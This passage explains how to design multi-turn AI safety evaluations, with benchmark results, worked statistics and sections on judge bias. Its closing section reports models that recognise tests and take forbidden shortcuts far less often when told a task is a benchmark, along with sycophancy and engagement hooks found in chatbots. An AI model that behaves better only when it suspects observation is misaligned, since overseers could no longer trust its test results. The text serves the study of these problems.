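The self-harm conversations are unusual in the opposite way, because they cover a small and difficult part of what people discuss and people chose to report them. Anthropic also ran these tests without the system prompt that Claude has on its website, where a separate program detects possible crises and shows a banner with sources of help. Measuring the rate in deployment would require a random sample of real use with all these protections in place. Anthropic's later study of requests for personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 9% of conversations, comes closer to such a measurement.

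### Real chats that began well

To study problems that first appear later in a conversation, a researcher can select conversations with a good first reply, because a bad one gives the model something to repeat or correct. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers looked for behavior that may encourage unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, such as flattery, claims to have human experiences, or hooks that prolong a conversation.

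Here a turn is a user message and its reply. The researchers began with 55,207 conversations of two to five turns whose first reply was clean. Filtering with increasingly capable models and a manual review left 229 conversations in which ChatGPT later broke at least one rule. For each conversation, they listed the rules that ChatGPT or one of three other models had broken, giving 728 checks. The first messages used in the main benchmark became public in May 2026, but the researchers keep the multi-turn conversations private so that developers can't train on them.

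Each tested model wrote a reply at every turn, always with ChatGPT's earlier replies in the context instead of its own. A check counted as failed if any of the model's replies broke the rule. The table compares the results with those for a separate set of 969 first messages:

| | Failed checks, first messages | Failed checks, conversations | First messages with a failure | Conversations with a failure |
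|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% | 32.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% | 40.7% | 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% | 53.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% | 61.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% | 68.2% | 76.0% |

Part of the rise comes from extra chances to fail, because each check in a conversation covers an average of about 2.4 replies. If Grok 4.7 had an independent 13.8% chance of breaking a rule in each reply, it would fail about 30% of the checks, but it failed 20.1%. The same calculation gives 59% for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 64.7%. These comparisons are rough because the conversations and the first messages test different mixtures of rules.

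The researchers kept conversations in which ChatGPT later broke a rule, so the later messages are probably harder than usual. This selection may also affect some models more than others. GPT-4o failed 59% of the checks that came from ChatGPT's original replies, but only 25% of those the researchers added after trying three models, including GPT-4o. Even when ChatGPT's first reply followed the rules, the tested model's first reply might not have.

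The method is still useful for comparing models on messages that real people wrote. Models ranked similarly on first messages and on conversations (rank correlation 0.73), but the conversations revealed weaknesses that did not show up in the first messages. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from sixth on first messages to 14th on conversations, mainly because it used flattery and humanlike speech much more often.

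### Rates per turn and per conversation

A rate per turn gives the risk in a single reply, while a rate per conversation gives the risk to someone who stays for the whole conversation. In a smaller experiment, Huang, Zhu and colleagues had a simulated user continue 270 conversations for three more exchanges, and tracked each rule separately. When the first reply had kept a rule, the next reply broke it 25.6% of the time, and the last one 31.5% of the time. At least one of the three later replies broke it in 45.9% of cases.

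If each of the three replies had failed independently at the lower rate of 25.6%, 59% of conversations would have contained at least one failure (1 − 0.744³). The measured figure was 45.9%, so the failures must have clustered in some of the conversations. A multi-turn evaluation should report this figure along with the failure rate at each turn and the number of replies. Without the rates per turn, a reader might conclude from the 45.9% that replies got much worse over time, when the rates rose only modestly. But those rates alone don't show how many conversations contained a failure.

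When the first reply had broken the rule, a later reply broke it again in 82.4% of cases. As with the runs of refusals that Simhi and colleagues measured, this doesn't show that one failure caused the next. To test that, the researchers would have had to replace the first reply and leave the rest unchanged.

### One question after four histories

That replacement is the basis of the fourth design. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model gives worse safety advice after it has already given bad advice. The researcher writes 200 final questions that make sense on their own and puts each one after four kinds of history:

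- no history
- a neutral conversation on an unrelated subject
- a conversation in which the model gave good advice
- a conversation in which it gave bad advice

The last three have the same length in tokens and the same number of messages. The model answers each question ten times after each kind of history, which gives 200 × 4 × 10 = 8,000 answers. These are invented results:

| History | Answers | Failures | Failure rate |
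|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
| Neutral | 2,000 | 120 | 6% |
| Good past conduct | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Bad past conduct | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |

The length effect is 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points, though this is the effect of having a neutral conversation of that length, not of length alone. The conduct effect is 15% − 3% = 12 percentage points. Length can't explain this difference, because the two histories are equally long.

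Compared with a neutral history, bad conduct raises the failure rate by 9 points and good conduct lowers it by 3, which accounts for the 12-point difference between them. A researcher who compared only bad conduct with no history would find an increase of 11 points, 2 from length and 9 from bad conduct. Comparing only good conduct with no history would show a fall of 1 point, because the effect of length offsets most of the improvement, and the researcher might conclude that the history hardly matters.

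The model can answer the final question without a history only if the question makes sense on its own, and many real messages, such as "Can you make it shorter?", don't. *TurnWise* (2026) rewrites a conversation as an equivalent single prompt and compares the model's replies to the two versions. If the replies from conversations win less than half of the comparisons, the model does worse in conversation than with a single prompt. The rewriting can also affect the result, as it did in Handa and Azad's search experiment.

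### Writing the histories

The histories of good and bad conduct should contain the same user messages and differ only in the model's replies. If the bad history also contained riskier requests, the 12-point difference would combine the effects of the user's behavior and the model's.

One pair of histories isn't enough, because the result could depend on its particular wording. With ten samples per question, the researcher can write ten pairs and use each pair once for every question. All 200 questions then follow the same ten pairs, so no question gets milder or more extreme histories than the others.

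The bad replies should also be ones that the tested model could have written. A careful model may treat crude, reckless advice in its own earlier turns as a mistake to correct, or as a sign that it is being tested. Researchers can avoid this by sampling many replies from the model and keeping the bad ones. If each history needs four bad replies and the model fails 1% of the time, ten histories take about 4,000 attempts. This is half as many as the main experiment needs, and it gives a much better idea of how the model responds to its own failures. If the model almost never fails, researchers have to use another model's bad replies, and the result then shows how the tested model recovers from that other model's mistakes.

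Fixing the user's messages leaves out any effect that works through the user. Li and colleagues noted this limitation in their own results, which came from replaying conversations with altered replies. A real person who gets bad advice may object, leave or ask for more of it, and each reaction would change what follows. The four-history design therefore measures the direct effect of the earlier replies on the next answer, and the total effect on a conversation could be larger or smaller.

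### Counting questions instead of answers

The experiment produces 8,000 answers but has only 200 questions. Ten answers to one question are likely to resemble each other, so they contain less information than answers to ten different questions. The researcher should therefore calculate the failure rate after bad conduct minus the rate after good conduct for each question, then average the 200 differences. If s is the standard deviation of those differences, the 95% margin of error is about

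1.96 × s / √200

The margin on a 12-point effect depends on how the failures are spread across questions. Suppose every question has a 3% chance of failure after good conduct and a 15% chance after bad. The per-question differences then vary only because each rate comes from ten answers, so s is about 12.5 points and the margin is 1.7 points. Suppose instead that 6 questions always fail after both histories, 24 always fail after bad conduct but never after good, and 170 never fail. The overall rates are still 3% and 15%, but s is 32.5 points and the margin is 4.5 points. Treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of 1.7 points in both cases.

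When the effect is concentrated in so few questions, collecting more answers per question doesn't help. Using 400 questions with five answers each requires the same total number of answers and lowers the margin of error from 4.5 points to 3.2. The researcher should also look at the 24 questions, since they may share a subject where the model is especially vulnerable.

The 2-point length effect is less certain. Its margin of error is 1.3 points if the effect is spread evenly over the questions, and 1.9 points if it comes from four questions that the model always fails after the neutral history and never fails without it. The margin is wider if the neutral history also improves some answers.

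### Order and resets

A cheaper test would put several final questions into one conversation, but each answer could then influence the next. The traditional response is counterbalancing, which means varying the order so that no question always comes early or late. With four questions, four conversations are enough:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | A | B | D | C |
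| Conversation 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Conversation 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Conversation 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each question appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. This spreads the influence of earlier questions evenly but doesn't remove it, as with Gallup's rotated questions.

The researcher can prevent answers from affecting each other by ending the conversation after each one and starting the next from its assigned history. The order of the 8,000 answers in the worked design then doesn't matter. This reset is complete only if nothing else carries over, so the researcher also has to turn off any memory feature and, when testing an agent, restore its workspace in case it left files or notes behind.

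### Judges with a history of their own

Evaluators often use a model to grade the answers, and they should give it a fresh context for each item, as Temkit advises. Otherwise, earlier items could affect later grades. If the answers are sorted by type of history, that carryover could be mistaken for an effect of the conduct in those histories.

The conversation history shown to a judge can affect its grade, even in a fresh context. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, the researchers saved pairs of weaker and stronger replies and swapped the histories shown with them. Switching from the weaker to the stronger reply raised the average score by 0.49. Showing the good history instead of the degraded one lowered it by 0.16, because the same reply looked worse after better writing. In the four-history design, a judge with this tendency would grade too harshly after good conduct and too leniently after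 bad, which would make the 12-point effect look smaller. Since the final questions can be understood without the history, the judge can grade each answer without seeing it.

A judge that can't see the conversation history will still make ordinary grading mistakes. Suppose the true failure rate is 15% after bad conduct in earlier turns and 3% after good conduct. If the judge misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, the measured rates would be 13.7% and 4.3%, and the effect would shrink from 12 points to 9.4. A researcher can estimate the judge's error rates by having people grade a sample of answers from each condition.

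Judges also differ in strictness. Huang, Zhu and colleagues had three models grade the same replies to first messages. Among the replies tested for hooks that prolong the conversation, GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49%. The judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the rates. Failure rates from different judges aren't comparable, so all four conditions of an experiment need the same judge.

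### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a real user. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one test. In another case, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

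A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during Anthropic's automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

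An experiment can tell a model that it is being tested and measure how its behavior changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. This line lowered the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls the result, which comes from one artificial task, very tentative. If it holds, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would make a test score a poor guide to ordinary behavior.

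When an evaluation compares histories, a planted history of bad advice may look more like a test than a neutral chat does. If the model then becomes more careful, the measured effect of the bad advice will be too small. Discarding answers that mention a test doesn't solve this. If 60% of answers after bad advice mention one and 20% of answers after a neutral chat do, the remaining answers in the two groups no longer come from the same mix of questions. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

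A researcher can add peralice's comparison to the four-history design by running every condition with and without the line about a benchmark, for 16,000 answers in all. If the conduct effect is about 12 points in both versions, suspicion probably has little influence on it. If the line reduces the effect to 4 points, the 12 points measured without it may be too low, because the model may already have suspected a test in some of those runs.
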